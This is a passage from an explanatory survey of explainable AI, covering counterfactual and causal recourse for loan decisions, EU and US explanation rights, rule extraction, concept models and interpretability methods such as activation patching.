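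Following the nearest counterfactual can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine a team that wants to increase the yield of its rice paddy by moving it uphill, where the temperature drops by one degree for every 100 metres. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's yield index is two points per 100 metres of altitude plus two points per degree. A paddy at 200 metres and 25 degrees scores 54, and the team wants 58. Changing only the altitude input to 400 metres gives 58. But moving the paddy there lowers the temperature to 23 degrees, so the index stays at 54. A greenhouse could keep the temperature at 25, but the comparison would have to include its cost.

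In general, changing only the variables named in a counterfactual produces the expected input if those variables don't affect any others. This condition holds for saving another 5,000 in the loan model, since savings don't affect income, but not for moving the paddy, which changes other variables too.

The prediction also depends on whether an action sets a variable or adds to it. The raise to 79,000 and the gift of 3,000 together bring the applicant's savings to 29,200, which is just enough for a loan. If we described the gift as setting her savings to 28,000, we would cancel the effect of the raise on her savings and predict a score of 219,000, which would lead to a refusal. Other actions change several fields at once. A new job may raise her income but reset her years with her employer, and if the model uses both fields, the second change may also affect its prediction.

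The search also needs to exclude impossible advice, such as lowering one's age. It can include an improvement in credit score that results from higher savings, but it shouldn't advise someone to "raise your credit score", because nobody can do that directly.

Karimi and colleagues tested their method on a German credit dataset. A classifier had rated a 32-year-old man a risky customer for a loan of 1,938 dollars over 24 months. In the nearest counterfactual, he was 38 and otherwise unchanged. Their method instead recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months in their causal model. They estimated that this took 42 per cent less effort than following the counterfactual. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, advice based on counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than theirs with one classifier and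 65 per cent more with another.

If the causal model is correct, the direction of this result was certain in advance, because the best option in a search over all feasible actions can't take more effort than any other action in the search. The size of the reduction is an empirical finding, but it depends on a formula the researchers chose for measuring effort and on causal equations they fitted by linear regression.

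### Advice from an uncertain causal model

A real lender doesn't know the savings equation. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* proves that, without the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action that affects other features will work, however much data they have, even from randomised experiments.

If the applicant were one of the imaginary savers whose habits reverse above an income of 77,000, any raise that took her past that figure would get her the loan. A lender who told her to wait for 85,000 would have asked for about five times the necessary raise. If she had other habits, she could reach 85,000 and still be refused.

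The paper therefore aims for actions that will probably work. One of its methods assumes that background factors add normally distributed noise, as U does in the savings equation. Instead of choosing a single curve for the effect of income on savings, it considers a whole range of curves and gives more weight to those that fit the data well. The result is a distribution of possible outcomes for one person. If h is now the classifier's estimated probability that the person qualifies, and the lender approves at 0.5, the method looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

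- average of h ≥ 0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of h)

where the average and the standard deviation are over the possible outcomes of the action. A larger γ gives a wider safety margin and usually a more demanding recommendation.

The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates how an action would affect people who resemble the applicant in every feature that the action can't change. In the loan example, a raise affects both features, income and savings, so the comparison group is everyone. Half of all people would qualify at an income of 74,000. This figure doesn't help the applicant, who already earns 75,000 and was refused because she saves less than most people. Adding a safety margin, so that 90 per cent of people would qualify, raises the figure to about 94,500. That income would be enough for her, but it is well above the 85,000 she needs.

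The researchers tested both methods on a simulated loan model with seven variables, such as education, income and the size of the loan. The table shows the percentage of people for whom the recommended action worked with three types of classifier.

| How the advice was calculated | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear causal model | 19 | 80 | 94 |
| One curved causal model | 41 | 87 | 92 |
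| Many weighted curves, with a margin | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average effect on similar people, with a margin | 94 | 95 | 100 |

With logistic regression, the linear model's recommendations were on average almost as large as those based on the true equations, yet four out of five failed. This is probably because the search stops as soon as it reaches the threshold, so even a small overestimate of an action's benefits leaves the person just short. The safety margin increased the average action, measured against the features' ranges, from 15.4 per cent with the linear model to 18.0 per cent with the weighted curves and 23.7 per cent with the average over similar people.

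All these methods started with the correct causal graph, and the simulation had no hidden common causes. The 100 per cent figures therefore show that the weighted curves can work when the equations are unknown but the graph is known. They are not estimates of how often such advice would work for real borrowers.

The choice between advice for one person and advice for a group also depends on what U represents. If the applicant's U of 2,500 reflects lasting circumstances, it makes sense to keep that value when predicting her savings. If it reflects a parent's illness that may be over by her next application, an average over similar people may be more accurate. If her U were redrawn from the population after a raise to 85,000, she would have about a 75 per cent chance of qualifying, whereas with U fixed at 2,500 she would be certain to qualify, but only barely.

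The three steps give the savings she would have had by now if her salary had been higher. Using that result to advise her about the future assumes that the same equations will continue to hold and that she will have time to save the extra 3,000.

### After the applicant follows the advice

Both ways of searching treat the lender's model as fixed, but lenders refit their models as new repayment records come in. The applicant may need a year to save another 5,000. If the lender has raised the threshold to 230,000 by then, it will refuse her again at a score of 225,000, even though she did what the explanation implied.

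Even refitting on similar data can have this effect. If the form asks for savings at the start and end of the month, the model may give more weight to either figure, depending on the training run. An applicant who makes a deposit mid-month could qualify if the model gives more weight to the end-of-month figure, but the deposit would barely change her score if a refitted model gives more weight to the earlier one.

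The advice can also make the old model wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender approves applicants with at least an 88 per cent chance of repaying. Among people with savings of 30,000, 90 per cent repay, compared with 80 per cent of those with slightly less. The lender tells 100 refused applicants that they need 30,000, and they borrow the difference from relatives. How many of them would repay a loan depends on why people with more savings repay more often.

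If savings help people to repay by covering instalments in a bad month, the borrowed money may do the same. About 90 of the 100 then repay, and the pattern still holds. If steady work explains both savings and repayment, the money makes no difference and only 80 repay. In a new dataset with equal numbers of these applicants and ordinary savers, 85 per cent of the people with savings of 30,000 then repay. A model refitted to this data puts them below the lender's limit, so it rejects people who follow the old advice and also people who saved the whole sum themselves and would have qualified before.

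Advice that improves a person's true prospects is therefore more likely to remain valid after retraining than advice that improves only the score. It may still fail, because a lender may also tighten its rule for reasons unrelated to the applicants, such as a rise in its own borrowing costs.

Adding a causal model of the inputs doesn't solve this problem. Karimi and colleagues' search stops when the decision changes, and its equations describe income and savings but not repayment. If borrowing money from relatives is the easiest way to reach the threshold, the search will recommend it whether or not it makes repayment more likely. Their experiments also keep the classifier fixed and don't track repayment, so the success rates don't cover either risk. To find actions that improve a borrower's prospects, the lender would need to know what causes repayment and limit the search to actions that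 make it more likely.

The difference is even clearer in medicine. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to estimate women's risk of diabetes. One explanation of its scores was that a woman would have a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test were 154.3. This correctly describes the network, but it does not establish whether a treatment that brought her insulin to that level would change her risk. Wachter and colleagues accept that doctors choosing a treatment may benefit from an accurate causal model.

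Editing one field at a time has an advantage for contesting a decision, though. In the earlier example, a faulty online form dropped a digit and turned savings of 31,000 into 3,100. If the lender tells that applicant she would have qualified with savings of 30,000, she can see that something is wrong, because she has more than that. Wachter and colleagues cite detecting such errors as a reason to do without a causal model, since a typing mistake in one field doesn't change the others.

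A lender could protect applicants by promising to approve those who follow its advice within a fixed period. The lender would then bear the losses if the advice raised applicants' scores without making them more likely to repay, so it would have a reason to find out which changes improve repayment.

### What the law requires

Since the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have disagreed about whether it creates a legal right to an explanation. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that it contained no such binding right. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the introductory text that has no binding force of its own. They presented counterfactuals as something companies could offer even if the law did not require it.

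The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. According to the judgment, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it sent her even indicated that her credit standing was very good.

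The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this amounts to "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it produced. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The court's main reason was that the GDPR also gives people the right to contest such decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for them.

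An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose, among other things, the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An explanation that only a specialist can follow doesn't help the customer object.

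The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation. Because the suggestion concerns the data, a lender could follow it without a causal model of how people save, by telling the applicant that she would have qualified with an income of 100,000 or savings of 30,000.

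But the court presents a counterfactual as one suitable way to explain a decision, and it may not be enough alone. People are entitled to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. An applicant who is told "You would have qualified with savings of 30,000" doesn't learn that the lender also considered income. A better explanation would add that the lender's rule counts each dollar of savings five times as much as a dollar of income.

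A company can't refuse access simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that generally deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

The EU has since added a second right, which also covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies to most uses the act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The organisation using the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the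 role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 doesn't mention what the person could change.

The date from which people can rely on Article 86 is less clear. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*). It kept the act's general application date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only certain obligations, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The new date for the rules on the listed high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

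Article 86 is in Chapter IX, separate from most of those rules. The European Commission's original proposal, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces, delayed only the first three sections of Chapter III. If the final law has the same scope, the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the delayed sections include the one that determines which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until December 2027. The GDPR right that the CJEU recognised doesn't depend on either date.

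In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long entitled applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons, known as adverse-action reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) as guidance on meeting this duty when a decision relies on a complex algorithm. A later circular dealt with lenders' use of the CFPB's sample forms for giving these reasons.

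Neither circular is still in effect, because the CFPB (2025) withdrew many of its guidance documents on 12 May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the one on sample forms. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals aren't necessarily final, because the bureau is still reviewing the documents. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the statute, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, but they can no longer rely on the circulars for the bureau's current position on complex models.

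An applicant given a reason such as "insufficient savings" learns what counted against her, but not how much more she would have needed. The choice of reasons also depends on a baseline, as attribution scores do. A lender could list low income as a reason or leave it out, depending on whom it compares her with, but it would be true either way that she needed another 5,000 in savings.

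## Rules, concepts and reasons

An applicant who hears that she needed another 5,000 in savings knows what savings are. Many models use inputs that have no familiar names. A diagnostic program, for example, receives a photograph of a retina as hundreds of thousands of numbers. "The result would have been different if pixel 40,112 had been darker" could be a true causal statement about the program, but a doctor couldn't use it.

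The doctor lacks a symbolic relation, which is a relation between named variables or concepts that people can state as a rule and use in inference. The lender's rule is a symbolic relation, so the applicant can use it to check the arithmetic behind her refusal, contest the decision if one of her figures is wrong, and work out what would happen to a friend with a different income. But someone who wants to act on an explanation needs a relation that is causal as well as stated in terms she can reason with.

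### Two robots and a sum

The computer scientist Walid Saba argues that neural networks can't supply such terms. In BLOG@CACM's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, he imagines two robots that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). The first has procedures for arithmetic. It adds m to n by adding 1, m times, and multiplies by repeated addition. The second has learned from many worked examples. Saba compares its memory to a "fuzzy" look-up table, which returns the answer to the most similar question it has stored. Both robots answer 21, but only the first can show why or reliably evaluate sums unlike any in the examples.

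Saba builds on John McCarthy, a founder of AI who favoured logic. McCarthy predicted that if people built AI by empirical methods such as neural networks, even the designers wouldn't understand how it worked. Saba's explanation is that a network breaks its input into "microfeatures", small numerical components with no meaning of their own. Once the original components are lost, he argues, nobody can explain the output in terms of them. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) makes the same criticism of language models, whose knowledge is spread across millions of weights, none meaningful by itself.

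A list of weights is useless to an applicant, but a combination of parts can have a meaning that no single part has. No single transistor in a pocket calculator stands for multiplication, yet engineers can explain how the calculator multiplies because they know which groups of transistors form an adder. Nobody designs such groups in a trained network, so researchers have to look for them after training and test what they find by changing the network's internal states. Whether they can find them is an empirical question. Saba can't settle it with his second robot, because he stipulates that the robot looks things up.

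A model made of symbols can still be hard to understand. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls a model "fathomable" if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A very long list of if-then rules fails this test, even though each rule is readable.

### The failures Saba reported

Saba also gives examples of tasks that networks can't do. In one, he gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap. He reports that they never reached the goal and that random moves would probably have done better. He blames the architecture and concludes that such systems will never be able to plan, however large they become.

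Later tests seemed at first to support him. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models without tools on 50 random puzzles of this kind. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 per cent when the prompt included examples of a search procedure. In another test, a program listed the legal moves at every step and the models only had to pick one, but none solved any puzzle within 50 moves.

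A year later, Cheng and Ling (2026) got a very different result in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*. They used larger, four-by-four boards, some with blocked squares, and asked for the complete solution in one response, again without tools. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 reached the goal in all 960 of their trials. Four weaker models reached it in 56 to 84 per cent of theirs.

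Saba was wrong to say "never" about this task, although these boards were easier in one respect, because each had a shortest solution in which every move brought a tile closer to its place. The models' solutions also often used more moves than necessary. Astra found a shortest solution in 27 per cent of its trials and Opus 5.5 in only 10 per cent. But a four-by-four board without blocks has about ten trillion solvable arrangements, so it is unlikely that the models were looking up stored answers.

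The result also challenges his wider argument that explanation, understanding and generalisation depend on one another. If these networks can generalise to new puzzles, then either generalising doesn't require understanding, or the networks contain something that amounts to understanding, which somebody might be able to explain. But a network that solves every puzzle may still be completely opaque, so the result doesn't make a loan refusal easier to understand.

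Saba's other examples concern language. Guimarães is the ancient capital of Portugal, but someone who wants to know where the ancient capital is may never have heard of Guimarães. Saba claims that networks always treat the name and the description as interchangeable, because they work with values and not with references. This argument from architecture is doubtful, because a language model receives them as different strings of text.

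In another of his examples, someone visits Barcelona just after it has beaten Real Madrid and shortly before it votes on independence, so "Barcelona" refers to a city, a football team and a population. The models he tried identified the geographic location as both the winner and the voter. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) has a similar example about Russia moving into another country, where "Russia" must refer to an army rather than a location. Success at sliding puzzles is not evidence that a model can interpret such sentences correctly. But the failures of 2024 models don't show that every later network must fail too.

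### Rules fitted to a model's outputs

One way to get rules from an opaque model is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it:

1. Run the opaque model on many inputs and record its outputs.
2. Fit a short decision tree or list of rules to those outputs, ignoring what really happened in each case.
3. On new inputs, count how often the surrogate and the model agree. This percentage is the surrogate's fidelity.

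In 1996, Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from neural networks they had trained on four problems, including diagnosing heart disease. The trees agreed with the networks on between 86 and 96 per cent of new cases.

In the loan example, a surrogate could be a single rule that approves anyone with savings of at least 30,000. This rule ignores income, but it matches the lender's decisions about 92 per cent of the time in the invented population because people with high savings mostly have high incomes too.

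The errors are concentrated among people close to the threshold. The surrogate is wrong about one in five people with savings between 25,000 and 35,000. It also misleads the refused applicant. If she got a raise to 85,000, her savings would grow to 28,000 and the lender would approve her, but the surrogate would still predict a refusal. High fidelity therefore doesn't make an explanation faithful, because fidelity measures only whether the outputs match, and different calculations can often give the same output.

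The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected in 2019 to using such explanations for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader can't tell whether a given case is one of them. Rudin recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. She argues that this doesn't usually reduce accuracy when the inputs are already meaningful, as they are on a loan form.

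Zerilli replies that a simplified explanation can be good enough if it reliably predicts what the system will do. To show that a few rules can do this, he cites Dressel and Farid's 2018 study of a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. He writes that the program was predictable from a person's age and number of previous convictions, although it used 137 variables. But Dressel and Farid found that their two-variable model predicted reoffending about as accurately as the commercial program. This doesn't show that the model predicts the program's output, because two programs that are each right about two thirds of the time could disagree in up to two thirds of cases.

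Zerilli also discusses a surrogate that uses race when the original model uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. He accepts that this surrogate would be somewhat misleading but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. It could alert an auditor to unequal treatment. But a prisoner who relied on it to challenge his own score would be objecting to the use of race, which the model didn't use, and would leave its use of his criminal history unchallenged. Rudin's objection is therefore strongest when one person wants to contest a single decision.

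### Values that guarantee a decision

Logic-based methods avoid the problem of fidelity by reasoning about the model itself. A sufficient reason is a set of the person's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. Removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee. Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced sufficient reasons in 2018 under another name.

Take an applicant with an income of 90,000 and savings of 50,000, whose score is 340,000. To find a sufficient reason, we start with both values and try to do without each in turn:

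- If income can be anything from zero upwards, the worst possible score is 0 + 5 × 50,000 = 250,000. This is above 225,000, so we can drop income.
- If savings can be anything as well, the score can fall to zero, so we have to keep savings.

Her savings alone therefore guarantee the loan, as long as income can't be negative. If the form let self-employed people enter losses, someone with savings of 50,000 and a loss of 30,000 would score 220,000 and be refused.

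The method is less useful to the applicant refused with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. She would have got the loan with either a higher income or higher savings. Neither value guarantees the refusal by itself, so the only sufficient reason is her whole form. A range would be more informative: the lender refuses everyone who has savings of 25,000 or less and earns under 100,000.

The worst case is easy to find for the lender's linear rule, but finding it for other models can take a great deal of computing. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ possible forms, far too many to try one by one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva therefore proposed in 2019 to translate the model into logical constraints and use a solver to search for a form that breaks the guarantee. Dropping features one at a time requires only one search per feature, but each search can be slow. The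 remaining set may not be the smallest possible, because the result can depend on the order in which we try the features.

In 2020, Barceló and colleagues compared how hard these tasks are for three kinds of model.

| Model | Checking whether a set guarantees the decision | Finding the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | NP-hard |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Harder still |

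For the tasks that aren't fast, every known method can take exponentially longer in the worst case as the model grows, though solvers often do better in practice. The table also shows that some tasks are hard even for a readable model, such as finding the shortest guarantee for a tree.

A guarantee about a program's output is not a cause in the world. A temperature of 39 degrees on a form may guarantee that a program outputs "infection", but it doesn't give the patient an infection. The difference is easier to miss when software limits the guarantee to realistic forms. In Beckers's example, only people with savings of more than a million rent safety deposit boxes. If we give the solver this constraint, "has a box" becomes a sufficient reason for approval, even if the approval rule doesn't use the box field. The guarantee would fail if somebody with no savings rented a box.

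### Predicting concepts first

Pixels have no names that a doctor could use in a rule. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore split the prediction into two steps. A network g first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as bone spurs in an X-ray of a knee. A second model f then predicts the outcome, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone:

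- ĉ = g(x)
- ŷ = f(ĉ)

The training data must include labels for the concepts as well as for the outcome. Developers can train the two parts separately or together. If they train them together, they minimise the error on the outcome plus a constant times the error on the concepts, so a larger constant makes the network match the concept labels more closely.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on knee X-rays with ten concepts and on photographs of 200 species of bird with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had an average error (root mean square) of 0.42 on the severity scale, slightly less than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network was right 82.5 per cent of the time. A bottleneck model reached 80 per cent when its parts were trained together and 76 per cent when they were trained separately. The effect of named concepts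 on accuracy thus depends on the task, and probably on how well the chosen concepts cover what matters for it.

A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly reported a bone spur can correct that concept and let f recalculate the severity. For the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Such a correction is an intervention on the program, so it shows how the predicted severity depends on the reported spur, but not what would happen if a surgeon removed a real one.

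The concepts can also carry information that their names don't reveal, which researchers call leakage. This can happen because g usually outputs a probability instead of a plain yes or no. For example, a lender's model might use the concept "steady job". For people who certainly have steady jobs, g could learn to output 0.9 if they live in one postcode and 0.8 if they live in another, and f could learn to approve only people above 0.85. Everyone would see that they had been marked as having a steady job, but only those from the first postcode would get the loan. If an employee then confirmed the concept by setting it to 1, an applicant from the second postcode would be approved, even though the concept was already correct.

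Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept models learn such extra information, and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent it. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak, but it would also remove real uncertainty, for example about whether a faint shadow is a bone spur, and might make the predictions less accurate.

### Changing a concept in a picture

Someone who can't retrain a model can still try to explain it through concepts. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combine three components: the classifier, a causal model of the concepts, and a generator that redraws a picture when a concept changes. They then calculate the probability of sufficiency, which for one picture x is

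- P(ŷ_do(c = c′) = ŷ′ | x, ŷ)

This is the probability that changing concept c to c′ would have changed the classifier's output from ŷ to ŷ′.

They tried this on classifiers trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. One classifier judged whether a person was young. The researchers took the test pictures of people without grey hair whom it had classified as young, and used the generator to turn their hair grey. This changed the classifier's output for 32 per cent of the pictures (58 per cent for men and 18 per cent for women). Adding glasses changed it for only 0.2 per cent.

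The causal model matters when one concept affects others. Making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. For one woman, the classifier still labelled her "young" when the generator aged only her face, but "old" when the generator also added grey hair or glasses. The probability that ageing her would change the output was 12 per cent with these effects included, and would have been zero if the concepts had been independent. Bjøru and colleagues also calculated that this probability ranged from 12 to 14 per cent across all the causal models that had the same graph and fitted the data.

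Another classifier predicted whether the people who labelled the photographs would call someone attractive. The researchers compared their results for this classifier with those from TCAV, a method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. TCAV finds a direction in the network's activations that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it. It then calculates the share of pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the classifier's score. The table gives the results for young women whom the classifier had classified as unattractive, although the TCAV figures aren't limited to the young.

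| Change | Probability of sufficiency | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.03 | 0.995 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV picks up other features that tend to go with arched eyebrows. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that a change can raise nearly everyone's score slightly but rarely enough to alter the decision, in which case 0.995 and 0.03 would both be correct.

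These probabilities depend on how well the generator isolates a concept. The pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality than the others, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. The generator also sorted everyone into "young" or "old", so it could make a middle-aged face look younger or older when it was only supposed to change the hair. A language model chose the direction of many of the causal arrows. The example shows how to ask causal questions in words that people understand, but the accuracy of the answers depends on the quality of the causal model and the pictures.

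### Networks that work with symbolic programs

Saba would keep neural networks for tasks such as recognising images, alongside modules that reason with symbols. Neuro-symbolic systems combine the two in many ways. In a lender's version, a network could read the payslips and bank statements that applicants upload, and an ordinary program could then apply the rule to the figures. The applicant could check both figures and the arithmetic. If the network misread her savings as 3,100 instead of 31,000, she could see the mistake and have it corrected, even if nobody could explain why the network made it.

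The most impressive recent results are in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus combines language models with software that checks formal proofs, and in 2026 its developers reported proofs of several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Once the software accepts a proof, nobody has to trust the language model that suggested it, because every step follows from earlier ones by stated rules.

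The proof gives reasons for believing the theorem, but it doesn't explain why the network tried one step before another. This hardly matters in mathematics, but for a loan it matters whether the rule covers the whole decision. If a network also chose the number by which the lender multiplies savings, the applicant could follow every step of the calculation without knowing where that number came from.

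### Reasons and causes

When people explain a decision, they usually mention what they believed and what they wanted. A judge gives a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is remorseful and wants to help him reform. Zerilli argues that such explanations are often sufficient for AI decisions too. Anyone assessing a council's ban on tall buildings would learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority than from scans of the members' brains taken before the vote. Zerilli sees no reason to demand more of a machine that does the same job as a person, unless it has some special feature that calls for a deeper explanation.

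Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli uses "belief" for whatever plays the part of a belief in predicting a machine's behaviour, without claiming that machines literally have beliefs. A network's beliefs include its inputs and the generalisations it has learned, and its aim may simply be to assign a risk score.

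One of his examples is an imaginary program for parole decisions. One rule rates prisoners as high risk if their offence is above level 8 in seriousness and they are over 21, and otherwise as low risk. Another rates those who have behaved well as low risk and everyone else as high risk. We can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a level 7 offence will be rated low risk. But the rules conflict for a well-behaved 30-year-old with a level 9 offence. To predict his rating, we would also need to know which rule takes priority.

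In Zerilli's clearest case, the researchers who introduced LIME deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. LIME revealed that the classifier was using the snow. Zerilli paraphrases the explanation as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Since snow isn't a property of wolves, we can reject the classification as unjustified without knowing more about the network.

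Graff (2025) replies in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (*Minds and Machines*) that explanation methods don't reveal reasons at all. Philosophers have two main accounts of acting for a reason, and Graff argues that neither fits an opaque model. On the first account, reasons depend on states that cause or dispose someone to act. But a person who acts for a reason also takes something to count in favour of the action, and it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to that. On the second account, giving someone's reasons means showing the decision in a favourable light from that person's point of view. This requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and an explainer who can correctly answer further questions about why something counted in favour of the decision.

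The wolf example supports Graff. A person who believed snow indicated wolves might change her mind on learning that the photograph showed a sled race. If we asked why she had relied on the snow, she might mention where wolves live. LIME can't provide such reasons, and the classifier would go on responding to snow. Talk of beliefs encourages us to expect a system that can revise its beliefs and give reasons for them, which is why Graff warns that it could lead users to rely on these systems too much. He thinks causal explanation better describes what the methods provide.

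Zerilli can accept much of this. He grants that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs or aims would do just as well if it were equally short and useful for prediction. "The classifier tends to answer 'wolf' when there is snow in the picture" is as short as his version and supports the same objection. He also accepts that some cases, such as malfunctions and correlations nobody can make sense of, need a deeper explanation.

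*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* identifies another difference between people and machines. People tend to regulate their later behaviour to fit the reasons they give for a decision. A loan officer who says he refused someone because of low savings will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. Software that explains a model doesn't commit the model to anything. The lender can make a commitment by publishing its rule, but then the lender has to keep that commitment, not the model.

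A fact about a model can still give people a reason to trust its output. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that explanation methods can provide reasons that publicly justify the outputs of opaque systems used in science. He suggests they can do this despite some uncertainty about what caused an output, because scientists working without AI also draw conclusions that might be wrong. This is compatible with Graff's view. When chemical staining showed that a network had relied on tumour tissue, pathologists gained a reason to accept its classifications, whether or not the network had reasons of its own.

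*Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons* (Logins, 2025) suggests improving explainable AI by shifting its focus from causes to reasons. If reasons include what justifies a decision, the people who use the model will have to supply many of them. The refused applicant may ask why savings should count five times as much as income. A surrogate, a sufficient reason or a corrected concept can show her how this weighting affects her score. But whether the weighting is fair depends on why the lender chose it, and only the lender's staff can answer for that choice.

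## Interventions inside the network

Editing a form or redrawing a photograph shows how a model's output depends on its input. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers also change a neural network's activations, the many intermediate values it computes between input and output. If they can match activations to concepts that people use, they can explain a decision by the steps that produced it. Such a match would also answer Saba's argument that networks lose these concepts when they break up their input.

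### Experiments that repeat exactly

A lender can run the same application through a model repeatedly with one field altered. Experiments on the steps between input and output can be just as exact, because a network's owner can record every activation, set any of them to a chosen value, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore describe networks as completely closed and controlled systems in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

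A network is in effect a structural causal model whose equations are all known, but it lacks a description short enough for a person to use. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare the problem to studying the weather or an economy, where many small parts also interact. Researchers can measure and set the parts of a network precisely, which nobody can do with an economy.

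### Reading a state and replacing it

Researchers can look for a concept in a network by training a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the network's activations. If a probe can predict from one layer of a language model whether a text is in Spanish, that layer contains information about the text's language, but the rest of the network may not use it.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a network in which this is certain. It receives three numbers, x, y and z, and has three internal nodes:

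- A = x + y
- B = x + y + z
- C = z
- output = B

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the nodes contain 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read x + y from A without error. But if we set A to 100, the output is still 6, because nothing later in the network depends on A.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses a state:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations at a chosen place.
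2. Run it on another input, the base, and replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones.
3. Let the rest of the computation continue, and compare the output with the usual output for the base.

Researchers also use other replacements, such as zero or an average. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the result in Pearl's notation. Patching has an average effect on an output y if

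- average over x of p(y | do(h_S = h̃_S), x) ≠ average over x of p(y | x)

where x is the input, h_S stands for the activations of the chosen components S, and h̃_S for their replacements. In the three-node network, patching A or C does nothing, and patching B turns the output into the one for the source.

Geiger and colleagues compared probing and patching on BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge how two sentences relate. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The model got 88 per cent of new pairs right. To judge a pair, it helps to work out how the sentences' object phrases relate, such as "odd idea" and "idea". Probes found this relation in nearly every place the researchers tested, but patching found only a few places where it affected the answer in the expected way.

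For some purposes a probe is still enough. A company that wants to flag dangerous conversations needs only a reliable sign of them, just as a barometer is enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of probes used to monitor Google's Gemini models. The study reported a successful deployment, but also found that some probes failed to generalise.

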